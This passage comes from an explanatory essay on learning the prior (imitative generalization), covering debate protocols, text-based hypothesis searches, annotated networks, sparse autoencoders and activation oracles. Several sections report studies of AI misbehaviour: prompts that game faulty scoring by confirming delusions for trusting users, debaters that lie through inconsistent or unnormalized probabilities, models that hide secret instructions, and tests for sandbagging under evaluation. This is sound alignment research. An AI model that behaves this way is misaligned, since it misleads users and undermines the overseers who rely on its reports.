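Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct joint probability only if each sentence is judged given the sentences before it, as in Shah's first example. The later messages instead judge each sentence given all the others. If two sentences mean the same thing and each has a probability of 0.9, each is certain given the other, so this method gives 1, but the probability that both are true is 0.9.

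Splitting the text also works much better when the disagreement is concentrated in one place. Suppose z has 1,000 sentences and the debaters' disagreement is spread evenly over them. A total of 10^−30 then corresponds to about 93.3% per sentence, and a total of 10^−24 to about 94.6%. The totals differ by a factor of a million, but no human judge could tell which figure was right for any one sentence.

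### Whether safety margins would be enough

Shah expected that if the n-way assumption was only approximately true, a sufficiently intelligent system would eventually find a deceptive argument that exploited the difference. Developers might have to increase n as their systems became more capable, unless small errors in the prior turned out not to matter.

Irving disagreed that more intelligence always finds a flaw. He compared the problem to arithmetic on a computer, which rounds its numbers. For some calculations, mathematicians have proved a limit on the rounding error, so no amount of intelligence can find an input that causes a larger error. If researchers understood how the n-way assumption fails, they might likewise allow for a fixed amount of error. He also acknowledged that learning the prior might not work.

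For the scoring rule, a margin would be a limit on the error in log Prior(z). If the estimate were never wrong by more than 10 nats, a bad candidate could gain at most 20 nats on a good one. Over a billion examples, this is 20 billionths of a nat per example, so it would matter only when the two candidates fit D almost equally well. Unfortunately, those are the cases where the human prior is supposed to determine the choice, as in the husky example.

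The four-sided die shows why even such a limit is hard to get. In the lower row of the table, the true probability is zero, so any estimate above zero is wrong by infinitely many nats. Developers would have to keep statements with that kind of structure out of z or ensure that a debater could always expose them. Becker-Kahn therefore suggests classifying the structures that break the assumption. In a comment on Becker-Kahn's notes, Irving saw two ways to reach safety. Either the estimates are good enough that the remaining errors fall within the available margins, or something like eliciting latent knowledge succeeds and developers can restrict a model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

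### Consistency from one conversation to the next

A single debate may not reveal that a system's beliefs are inconsistent. Irving takes an example from the economist Tyler Cowen. Supply is elastic if producers respond strongly to a change in price and inelastic if they don't. In the example, a government stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it is inelastic. Irving assumed the economics was right without knowing whether it was.

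A system could then recommend a stimulus in one conversation and a higher minimum wage in another, answering any question about elasticity in whichever way suited the conversation. If both policies came up in the same debate, the opponent could cross-examine the system by questioning separate copies of it that can't coordinate their answers. The opponent would ask whether supply is elastic, and at least one of the recommendations would fail.

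Probabilities allow a subtler version of this. If only one of 1,000 possible outcomes can happen, a system could still give each a probability of 1% whenever someone asks about it. Each probability looks small, but together they add up to 1,000%. Irving called this "lie via normalization", since normalizing probabilities means making them add up to 100%. A debate that covers only a few outcomes can't reveal it. He thought that learning the prior, if it worked, would add something that debate and cross-examination lack, because estimating Prior(z) would require the system to sample statements widely and lower its probabilities when their total was too high.

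Hubinger instead proposed changing the rules of debate. A debater could point out that its opponent would have given an answer to some other question that is inconsistent with its present one. The debater would show this by questioning a copy of the opponent that had not yet seen the current question. Hubinger calls this "cross-examination of the zeroth debater". In the elasticity example, the debater would ask the copy about the minimum wage, and the copy's answer would count against the system's case for a stimulus.

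This deals well with contradictions between two or three answers. It is less useful for the 1,000 outcomes, because no small set of answers is inconsistent. Hubinger acknowledged this limit for a related scheme, market making, in which one model predicts what a person will end up believing and another looks for information that would change the person's mind. Market making can't correct an inconsistency that is spread too widely to show to a person. It assumes that every complex argument has a summary short enough for a person to read, which Hubinger thought very similar to the n-way assumption. Links from the summary to further text might help, since a person could follow them with the model's assistance.

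### A later protocol for joint probabilities

Irving later worked on a form of debate that handles joint probabilities explicitly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one. For example, a debater might claim that a very large number is prime, although a quick test shows that it is not. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of those claims must be false, but neither side can work out which.

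In the new protocol, a prover splits a claim into a few subclaims, and an estimator gives a joint probability distribution over which of them are true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until it reaches a simple question, which a human judges. The prover gains only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error. An estimator that doesn't know which range is false can give each one a small chance of being false. The prover doesn't know either, so it can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to its opponent's can always find probabilities that the opponent can't, on average, tell from the truth.

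That is progress on Irving's problem, since it lets a system report honestly on joint probabilities that nobody can calculate. But the proof covers only small groups of subclaims. The estimator has to represent every combination of true and false subclaims, and the main term in the computation it needs grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. Each additional subclaim multiplies the computation by about eight.

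The protocol also requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is changed with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority verdict changes only if at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong, so it is stable with ρ = 4 however many studies there are. An earlier version of the paper defined stability by conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The corrected version uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

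A claim that everything in z is true is much less stable than a majority verdict. If z has 1,000 statements and their errors never coincide, a 0.1% chance of error in each makes the whole claim certainly false, so ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise less work than checking an entire argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, and here the two are equal. Splitting the statements into smaller groups doesn't help, because the instability multiplies from one level to the next. The protocol also answers only yes-or-no questions, but the scoring rule requires a number. Developers could ask whether log Prior(z) is above −20, say, but they would still need a stable way to break that question into parts.

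## Searching for a background model written in text

Even with a reliable estimate of Prior(z), developers would have to find a background model worth scoring. Christiano's main practical worry was that this search could take far more computation than fitting a network directly to D, making the scheme uncompetitive. Finding the best z might be harder than finding good weights for a network. A predictor that must take z into account might be harder to train than one that only answers questions, and doing both at once might cause further problems. He was still fairly optimistic because these are concrete machine learning problems, and he expected researchers to solve such problems unless they proved impossible.

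### The cost objection

Training a network is efficient because its output changes smoothly with its weights. A single calculation, which takes only a few times as much computation as a prediction, gives the direction to adjust every weight at once. Text can't be adjusted this way because no word lies halfway between "snow" and "fur", so a search has to try changes and score the results. A page of 1,000 words, with 50,000 possible words in each position, has about 50 million versions that differ from it by one word. Scoring each of them on just 1,000 examples would take 50 billion predictions, and most of the pages would be nonsense.

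The predictor requires additional training and computation. A network that labels dogs directly only has to learn which photographs show huskies, but Christiano's predictor has to learn what people would answer under each z that the search reaches. It also has to process z along with every question. If z has 2,000 words and a question has 50, it processes 41 times as much text per answer as it would for the question alone. Developers can reduce this extra processing fairly easily by processing z once and storing the result.

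A reader of *Eliciting latent knowledge* also objected that matching what people would infer from x and z might be harder for a model than learning the answers to x. The report describes a large predictor, which models the world, and a smaller reporter, which answers people's questions about what the predictor has learned. Someone replying to a related proposal elsewhere in the discussion of the report guessed that training the reporter might cost 10% as much as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's cost would then add little to the total, but restricting how the predictor learns could be very expensive. Learning the prior changes how the system makes its predictions, so its extra cost falls on the predictor.

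There is still a good reason to search for z. Barnes told AXRP host Filan that debate is very inefficient at drawing out rules of thumb that are supported mainly by having worked on all the training data. To check such a rule in a debate, someone would have to go through the data again each time it came up. A search for z checks the rule once, and people can rely on the result afterwards.

### Imitating the people who propose hypotheses

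Christiano's remedy is to let people guide the search. They write hypotheses from scratch or suggest changes to the current z, and a model learns to imitate them. In doing so, it learns to represent each hypothesis they might write as a short list of numbers, called a code. The search is then over codes instead of text. Because the codes vary smoothly, the efficient method for training networks works again, and the predictor can take the code as input instead of the text.

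This assumes that learning to imitate people's proposals is easy compared with the rest of the work, and that searching the codes is easier than searching the weights of a comparable network. He found both assumptions quite plausible. The search can find only hypotheses that the imitated people might have proposed, which keeps the candidates intelligible but rules out good explanations that would not occur to anyone.

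Large language models have largely fulfilled the first hope, although nobody built them for this purpose. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can suggest ten reasons why some photographs carry a certain label, and revise them when they fail. Most recent methods therefore skip the codes and have a language model write and rewrite the text directly. *Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) states the general idea that a model's parameters can be a passage of ordinary language that people can understand. One of the main advantages it lists is that people can easily add what they already know about a problem. This brings in human knowledge but doesn't measure how plausible each candidate is.

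### Turning numbers into descriptions

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, come closest to Christiano's search through codes. Their z is a list of predicates, which are short descriptions that are either true or false of a given text, with a numerical weight for each. If φ(x) is the list of ones and zeros that the predicates give for a text x, and w is the list of weights, the probability of x is proportional to

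e^(w·φ(x)).

For example, suppose "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. An English text about cooking then scores −5 and a Spanish text about football scores 3. The model therefore makes the Spanish text e^8 (about 3,000) times as probable as the English one.

To improve a predicate, the search temporarily replaces it with a list of numbers, which it compares with a neural network's numerical representation of each text. It adjusts these numbers, using the same method that trains neural networks, until they fit the data well. It then ranks a sample of texts by how closely they match the numbers, and a language model suggests descriptions of the texts that rank highest. The search takes the five descriptions that agree best with the numbers and keeps the one that fits the data best. Then it moves on to the predicate that is now least useful.

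Zhong and colleagues tested this method on collections of texts for which they already knew the right predicates. They measured the results with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls with both missed and false matches. The method averaged 0.64 over five collections. The average fell to 0.56 when they replaced the numerical step with randomly chosen suggestions from the language model, and to 0.27 when they only asked the language model for predicates. Most of the improvement therefore came from repeatedly testing written candidates against the data, and the numerical step added less.

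The method sometimes found a related concept instead of the right one. In a collection of encyclopedia entries, it found "music" where the right predicate was "artist", and it used one predicate about species for both "plant" and "animal". Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the search is slow, because a language model has to judge every text against every candidate, and that some of the predicates it finds are redundant. The score contains no term for plausibility, so an odd predicate scores higher than a sensible one if it fits slightly better.

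### One full iteration

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, include a prior. A concept bottleneck model answers a few questions about each case that people can understand, and then makes its prediction from those answers alone. Here the questions are the readable part of z. If φ₁(x) to φ_K(x) are the answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the probability that y = 1 is

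1/(1 + e^−(θ₀ + θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_Kφ_K(x))),

where the θs are weights learned from the data. Earlier methods needed a fixed list of candidate questions at the start, often hundreds or thousands of them. Feng and colleagues have a language model propose new questions during the search.

One of their applications was predicting from doctors' notes which heart-failure patients would have to return to hospital. The model used four questions and was trained on data from 1,000 patients. Suppose the current questions ask about hypertension, drug use, uncontrolled diabetes and a complex medical history, and the search has reached the question about hypertension. Before the search, a language model listed the key phrases in every note.

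The search drops the hypertension question and picks 500 of the patients at random. On these patients, it fits a simple model that predicts readmission from the other three answers and the key phrases, to find which phrases add the most to the prediction. Suppose these are "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury". The search gives these phrases to the language model, which proposes several replacement questions, with a probability for each. It might give 0.4 to "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" The language model then reads all 1,000 notes and answers the proposed questions for each patient.

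The 500 patients who played no part in the proposal now decide whether the new question replaces the old one. Let A be the outcomes of the patients used for the proposal and B the outcomes of the others. With the other three questions held fixed, Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of a question c proportional to

P(c) × P(A|c) × P(B|A, c).

A language model that reasoned perfectly from its own prior would propose c with a probability proportional to P(c) × P(A|c). The search belongs to the same family as Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, and its rule corrects for how often the language model proposes each question, so those two factors cancel. In the simplest version, with one new question c′, the search accepts c′ with probability

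P(B|A, c′) / P(B|A, c),

or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. If the kidney question lowers the log probability of B by 1 nat, the search still accepts it 37% of the time, but if it lowers it by 5 nats, less than 1% of the time. Accepting some slightly worse questions lets the search collect a range of models that the data leave open. The final prediction averages over them, so z is a posterior and not a single best guess.

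This arrangement avoids having to assign a number to Prior(z), because the prior enters only through the questions that the language model tends to propose. But this is the language model's prior, not the one people would endorse after reflection. The cancellation is also only approximate, because language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

Feng and colleagues prove that these imperfections stop mattering as the data grow, provided the data are IID and some technical conditions hold. The search then settles on the questions with the best expected logarithmic score, even if the language model's prior is poor or inconsistent. This also has a drawback for learning the prior, because with enough data a question about snow would still beat any question about the dog that fitted D slightly less well. Holding back half of D for the decision would not change that.

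The search needs about one query to the language model per case in each iteration. With four questions and five rounds, 1,000 patients require about 20,000 queries, while an older method with 1,000 fixed questions would need a million answers. A dataset of a billion examples would still take 20 billion queries. To reduce that number, Feng and colleagues suggest future work that uses only a sample of the data in each iteration.

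### Written questions against a trained network

Feng and colleagues also used the method to tell bird species apart within each of 37 families, with four to ten questions per family. They compared it with ResNet-50, an image-recognition network pretrained on ordinary photographs, after retraining its last layer on the birds. Average accuracy was 68.0% for the written questions (95% interval 61–75%) and 66.4% for the network (61–72%). The intervals overlap almost completely, so this is best read as a tie. A concept bottleneck model that used 312 features chosen and labelled by people reached 65.8%. Retraining the whole network, or starting from a stronger one, might have changed the order.

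The researchers also showed each model a species that was absent from its training. No available answer was right, so a good model should have been uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly across the answers. The network scored 0.914, the searched questions 0.865, and the other concept bottleneck models between 0.63 and 0.84. Readable questions therefore did not make the model more uncertain than the network, although searching for them with this method seems to have helped. The test measures uncertainty, not accuracy, so it does not show whether written questions would identify more huskies on grass.

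Readable questions do make it easier to see why a model is uncertain. One test picture showed a dog wearing rainbow-coloured wings. When asked whether the picture showed vibrant feathers, the language model returned 0.5, with the explanation that the wings were colourful but had no real feathers.

In the bird experiment, the language model was not told that the labels were species. This made the test harder, but people reject the snow rule because they know that the label describes the animal, and the model did not have that information. The hospital experiment came closer to using human judgement. Four clinicians rated how relevant each question was to readmission, from 1 to 3. The questions found by the search averaged 2.5, while those from the other methods averaged at most 2.1. Adding the questions to the hospital's existing model raised its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients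 by risk, from 0.60 to 0.64, although the 95% interval for the new AUC was 0.58 to 0.70. The clinicians rated the questions after the search, so their sense of what was plausible did not affect the result.

Feng and colleagues also describe a way in which a text-based system can seem better than it is. A person who sees a bird with a blue breast will say no when asked whether the breast is gray. Some concept bottleneck models allow intermediate answers and might answer 0.2 because the breast is blue or the head is gray. The prediction step can use the 0.2 as a clue to the species. The question is readable, but part of the information is in how the model answers it. When the researchers required answers that a person could give, such models no longer did as well. A search for z has to prevent this, or the text with the best score may not contain the knowledge that produced the score.

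### Prompts against reinforcement learning

A prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives with a task, can also be a z. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) searches for better prompts without changing the model's weights. In each round, the model attempts a few training examples using a prompt from a pool of candidates. A language model reads the attempts, the scores and any error messages, identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, the search adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger validation set. The search returns the prompt with the highest average score on that set.

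One task was to write the second search query for a question whose answer is spread over several documents. The prompt began as a single line and grew into a detailed guide, with advice such as searching for the wider region if the first search found only a small parish within it. A person could read the guide and judge whether it made sense.

Agrawal and colleagues compared their method with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each task. The scores in the table are percentages.

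| Task | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | Prompt search | Attempts used by prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (verifying claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
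| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

The prompt search averaged 54.9 and reinforcement learning 48.9, and the search used between about 3 and 13 times fewer attempts over whole runs. The paper's best-known figure, up to 35 times fewer, counts only the 678 attempts it took to find the best prompt for IFBench, and nobody running the search could have known at that point that it was the best. An attempt is one scored run of the task, so these counts leave out the work of rewriting prompts and updating weights.

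Reinforcement learning scored six points higher on AIME, or about two of the 30 problems. The difference is small but in the expected direction. Advice can tell a model to look for the wider region, but it is harder to write down what practice adds to mathematical skill. How much knowledge text can hold is a separate problem, and a larger one for Christiano's purposes.

The experiments also confirm that a search over text gets stuck easily. When the search always worked on the prompt with the best average score, it usually found one good idea and then used its remaining attempts on refinements that failed. Agrawal and colleagues instead keep any prompt that is the best on at least one example, unless another prompt makes it redundant, and work most often on those that are best on the most examples. On four of the tasks, this gave an average score of 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always working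 on the prompt with the best average.

The most encouraging result for learning the prior is that prompts found using one model also helped another. Unchanged prompts found using Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0, not far below the 65.2 from prompts found for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Christiano's scheme needs something similar, since the z selected using a stand-in for people has to work for people too. But both models here were language models, so the result doesn't show that a person would have benefited as much.

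No person judges plausibility during the search in any of these methods, but they differ in what else they lack.

| Method | Background model | Reader | Source of the prior | Also missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates | Descriptions with numerical weights | A language model that checks each description, and a formula | The descriptions that a language model suggests | Any plausibility term |
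| Concept questions | Yes-or-no questions with numerical weights | A language model that answers each question, and a formula | The questions that a language model tends to propose | Protection from a shift between D and D* |
| Prompts | Written instructions | A language model with fixed weights | The revisions that a language model suggests | Any plausibility term, and a score based on probabilities |

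The last entry matters because the prompt search counts successes, and there is no natural way to convert between successes and plausibility measured in nats. The search can use written comments from human graders, who could object to an implausible instruction. But their objections would only influence the next revision, and the search would still choose the winning prompt by its success on the tasks.

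### Whether readable instructions reveal bad strategies

A readable z should let people notice when a system has learned something they would reject. Biddulph and Carroll tested this in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (updated June 2026). They applied the same prompt search to three tasks with deliberately faulty scoring, then compared the prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning on those tasks.

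In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the scoring rewarded models for following it. In another, simulated users described delusional or speculative ideas. Notes from earlier conversations showed which users trusted AI uncritically, and the scoring rewarded models for agreeing only with those users. In the remaining task, a model built chains of linked words and then criticized its own work. A grader read the criticism and could reject links whose flaws the model had admitted, which gave the model an incentive to insist that there were none.

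Most of the prompts that led to frequent cheating described the cheating openly. One prompt for the task with delusional users gave a complete procedure: check the notes, debunk the idea if the user is a skeptic, and confirm it if the user follows advice without question. Models that had learned to cheat about as often through reinforcement learning mentioned the cheating less consistently in their written reasoning, and very rarely mentioned that they treated trusting users differently. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can cheat without reasoning first. Written reasoning would probably reveal more cheating on tasks where cheating takes planning, such as programming.

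The researchers then had a language model delete the objectionable instructions. The score under the faulty rule generally fell, and the score for what they wanted rose. This resembles the 2016 experiment in which crowd workers struck out irrelevant words, but here the deletions can remove a whole strategy. Each run produces only one prompt, so a person could also check it.

However, a hypothesis can describe a bad strategy and still be plausible. "This scoring rewards agreement with trusting users" is a true statement about the training data, and many people would find it easy to believe. Prior(z) would hardly penalize it, and it fits D very well, so Christiano's search might well keep it. The benefit would come when people read the statement and decided that it should not affect their answers on D*. This works only if z states the flaw as a fact about the scoring and not as an instruction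 to follow, just as the account of huskies mentions the snow in D as a fact about the photographs.

In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, and that a search that makes a few large changes may miss strategies that many small adjustments can find. They narrowed the gap by giving the prompt search examples of the trained model's answers, which helped even when the examples left out the model's reasoning. A developer could therefore let ordinary training find a strategy and then use the search to describe it, though anything the prompt failed to reproduce would remain unexplained. Barnes similarly hoped to extract something explainable from a large network.

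A commenter on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* saw "big similarities to imitative generalization" and knew of no other experiments on that idea. An important difference is that the instructions only have to describe what the search adds to the model's existing behaviour. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism before the search started, so the optimized prompt did not need to mention it. When a language model reads the prompt, the system can therefore misbehave in ways the prompt doesn't mention.

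Biddulph and Carroll measured whether a prompt described the cheating, but their post reports no test of whether people who had read a prompt could predict what the model would do. Such a test would be very close to Christiano's measure of fit, with the model's answers replacing the labels in D. Some of their examples suggest that people would fail to predict some of the model's behavior. After the deletions, one prompt still described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script. This description made the model more likely to copy an answer from a fake script in the question. Another prompt still recommended words such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which tended to make the model confirm users' delusions with pseudoscience.

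Agrawal and colleagues found a more extreme case by reversing their search to look for instructions that made a model do worse, while requiring that the prompt not contradict the task. The resulting prompt mixed instructions to give the answer in the usual format with trivia: honey never spoils, the Nile is the longest river, and dolphins sleep with one eye open. A person reading it would have found it odd but harmless. With it, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on AIME problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the words "final answer" instead of an actual answer.

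Christiano's scheme has some protection against such effects because it scores z by what people would answer after reading it. Facts about honey would not change how a person solves a mathematics problem, so a faithful stand-in for that person would ignore them too. The prompt searches lack this protection because they reward any wording that changes the model's answers in the right direction, even if it would mean nothing to a person.

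## Background models too large for a person to read

Recent searches have found prompts and lists of questions that fit on a few pages. They can be this short because their readers already have most of the knowledge they need. For example, a person can use the description "a husky resembles a wolf" because they can already pick out fur, ears and a muzzle in a photograph.

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes imagines a labeller without this advantage, a blind person who receives each photograph as a list of numbers. The text would have to explain how to combine the numbers to find edges, how to combine edges into shapes, and so on up to a whole dog. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, is about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. A simple edge detector that covers three by three pixels multiplies 27 numbers at each of about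 50,000 positions, or about 1.35 million multiplications per photograph, and a classifier has dozens of such detectors in its first layer.

Sighted labellers don't notice this difficulty because people are very good at seeing. Barnes thought it much less clear how to help a person follow instructions about a subject such as protein folding. Even with dogs, a few examples probably teach someone to recognize a breed better than a written description does, and the description might need diagrams.

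In a comment on his post, Christiano said he expected the best z to be about as large as a network's weights, because the weights already condense D and the scheme only has to compete with that network. Even a network with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, would take a person about 250 years to read at one weight per second without sleeping. Christiano originally suggested an immense text that another model produces on request. Barnes suggested keeping the network and attaching explanations to its parts.

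### A network with written annotations

In Barnes's version, z consists of a network's weights and annotations that describe what its parts do. For example, neuron 327 might have the annotation "indicates dog ears," and the final output neuron "indicates a husky." Developers first train the network on D so that it contains useful features, then adjust the weights and annotations together. The scoring rule stays the same, except that people judge the plausibility of the weights and annotations as a whole and use both to predict the answers in D.

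To label a photograph, a person runs the network and checks which annotated parts respond. If the parts for a fluffy coat, pointy ears, a tail and paws all respond strongly, the person can conclude that the dog is a husky. The blind labeller could do this too, because the network's parts process the pixels and the labeller doesn't need to know how. The annotations might also help with questions the network wasn't trained on, such as whether a dog's tail is visible.

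However, false annotations can still fit D well. Suppose the network has learned to detect snow, and an annotation calls the snow detector a husky detector. In D, all the huskies and no other dogs are on snow, so people who trust the annotation label every photograph correctly. Only the plausibility term can penalize the false annotation. Barnes hoped people would notice the mistake in the connections between parts. If a strong signal from a part labelled "snow" could activate the part labelled "husky" with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, they would reject the combination as implausible.

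This works if the annotation for the snow detector is accurate. If it wrongly reads "thick white fur", the connections look correct. Looking at the photographs in D that activate the detector wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they show both snow and fur. But people could test the detector on the unlabelled photographs in D*. They don't need to know a dog's breed to see that it has thick fur and that the detector isn't responding.

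A more serious loophole is an annotation that tells people to trust a black box. In the extreme case, z's only annotation is that the output neuron is right about the breed. People who accept it repeat the network's answers, including any that come from the white-pixel rule. This is the "copy this big neural net" candidate again, and on a large dataset its better fit would outweigh any fixed penalty for being implausible.

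Forbidding all black boxes would defeat the purpose, since the blind labeller depends on them. A possible compromise is to allow only those whose output people can check. Any sighted person can check an ear detector on new photographs, but Barnes's labellers can't check a breed detector because they don't know the breeds. In forecasting or biology, few intermediate quantities may be as easy to check as ears. Barnes left open what kind of annotations would let a person use everything a network has learned, or judge whether its computation is plausible.

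### Microscope AI

Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, has much the same aim. As Barnes describes it, developers train a network, use interpretability tools to study what it has learned, and apply that knowledge to help people do the task. They never use the network itself. This avoids deploying anything that resembles an agent, and people can inspect each concept before they rely on it.

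There is some evidence that this can work for images. OpenAI Microscope is a collection of visualizations that show what the neurons and layers of several image networks respond to. According to Barnes, the team that made it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by exploring it.

Microscope AI involves training a network and then trying to explain whatever network results. Barnes's scheme searches for an explainable network from the start, so a network that is easier to explain can beat one that fits D slightly better. With a billion examples, however, it can win only if the difference in fit is no more than a few billionths of a nat per example. Both approaches require explaining what the network has learned in terms people understand, but some of its concepts may have no human counterpart.

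### Naming what a network has learned

Single neurons are usually hard to annotate because each responds to several unrelated things. Researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate these. It converts the list of numbers that represents a piece of text inside a language model into a longer list, in which all but a few entries must be zero. It also learns to reconstruct the original list from the longer one. Any one text involves only a few concepts, so the entries in the longer list, called features, often come to match single concepts.

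Researchers name a feature by showing a language model some texts that activate the feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, and asking what distinguishes the two groups. They then test the name by having a language model mark which texts contain the named concept and comparing its marks with the feature's activity.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* to find what predicts an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts, selected the features that best predicted the outcome, and had GPT-4o propose three names for each feature. For each feature, they kept the name with the highest F1 score on 200 texts, half with high feature activity and half with low.

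They also proved a limit on how much predictive power an inaccurate name can lose. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the difference in its average between texts that activate the feature and texts that don't. If the named concept takes the feature's place, S changes by at most

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(a, b),

where a is the share of texts without the concept and b is the share that don't activate the feature. Precision is the share of texts with the concept that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that contain the concept. Suppose the feature and the concept each occur in 10% of headlines, and precision and recall are both 90%. Then δ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The named concepts that significantly predicted clicks had differences between 0.09 and 0.26. A feature with a difference of 0.13 could therefore, in the worst case, have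 a fairly accurate name with a difference of only 0.02.

In practice the names did much better than this. Movva and colleagues produced 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. When a language model judged new texts from the names alone, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were significant predictors. The best of three other methods, Zhong and colleagues' predicate search, produced 24. On the speeches, the autoencoder method took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. The predicate search took 15 hours and cost about $70, although it used less than a fifth as many speeches. At that rate, the predicate search would take more than 80 years on a billion examples.

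One of the hypotheses from the speeches was a real-life snow rule, in which the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" appeared to indicate a speaker's party.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system that keeps testing each hypothesis with new experiments. The original speeches came from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans had the majority. When the system tested this hypothesis on an earlier Congress with a Democratic majority, the effect reversed, because the phrase is a procedural formula that the majority party uses more. The system rejected the hypothesis, which the autoencoder method had kept. Overall, the system found 22 valid hypotheses and 1 spurious one, compared with 15 and 3 for the autoencoder method.

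The name of this feature was perfectly accurate, so a faithful annotation doesn't rule out a bad generalization. A person who knows how Congress works could have rejected the hypothesis as implausible. The system instead used labelled speeches from another Congress, but nobody has labels for D* in Christiano's problem. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers use such knowledge earlier. They list other variables that might matter, which could include who holds the majority, and the method accounts for them when it selects features. This only helps with variables that somebody thinks of.

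Autoencoders also lose information. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss a study of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, in which classifiers using an autoencoder's features did no better than those using the language model's original activity. They note that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original. People reading an annotated network's named features therefore can't recover what the autoencoder left out. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are still very useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. This is usually the case in a search for z.

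### Models that explain activations

Instead of giving every feature a fixed name, developers could let people ask questions about a network's activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer such questions. The question contains placeholder symbols, and at each of them the researchers add a vector v from the network under study to the oracle's own internal vector h:

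h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The scaling makes the added vector as long as h, whatever its source. The oracles trained on about a million examples, made up of questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the passage that had produced the activity. Training an oracle for Qwen3 8B took only ten GPU-hours.

To check whether the answers were true, Karvonen and colleagues used models with known secrets. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 models to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that examines a model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction that the model followed but would not reveal, the figures were 59% and 52%.

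The oracles were not trained on activity from fine-tuned models, so these results show real generalization. This is also a reason for caution, because an oracle's annotation is then the output of a network under distribution shift, which learning the prior was supposed to avoid. A person who relied on the oracle for the secret word would be misled about four times out of five.

Later tests found other faults. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of publicly released oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. The scoring rule offers some protection against vague answers, since a plausible annotation such as "this part concerns animals" hardly helps anyone label D. Omissions are harder to deal with. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and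 what an oracle can put into words, and examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. A network may therefore be using the concept of snow even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

*Foundation Models for Oversight*, from the AI research organization Transluce, proposes checking explanations by experiment. An assistant would turn each question about a model into a short program that anyone can run. To find out whether a model does worse on purpose when it recognizes a test, for example, the program would give it the same tasks with and without a line announcing a safety evaluation, then compare the quality of the answers. Transluce wants to train the assistant on the results of about 100,000 such programs, each with about 10,000 inputs. For the husky network, a program could replace the snow in photographs with grass and record whether the "white fur" detector still responds.

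This is only a plan so far, and it still needs a good prior. Transluce acknowledges that the choice of inputs acts as the assistant's prior, and that an unnatural choice could lead to poor inferences.

Of these studies, the one by Movva and colleagues comes closest to Barnes's measure of fit, because a language model had to apply the names to new texts. Even in that study, a statistical formula made the final prediction. None of the studies tested whether people could use an annotated network to label new cases.

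### A text that a model unpacks on request

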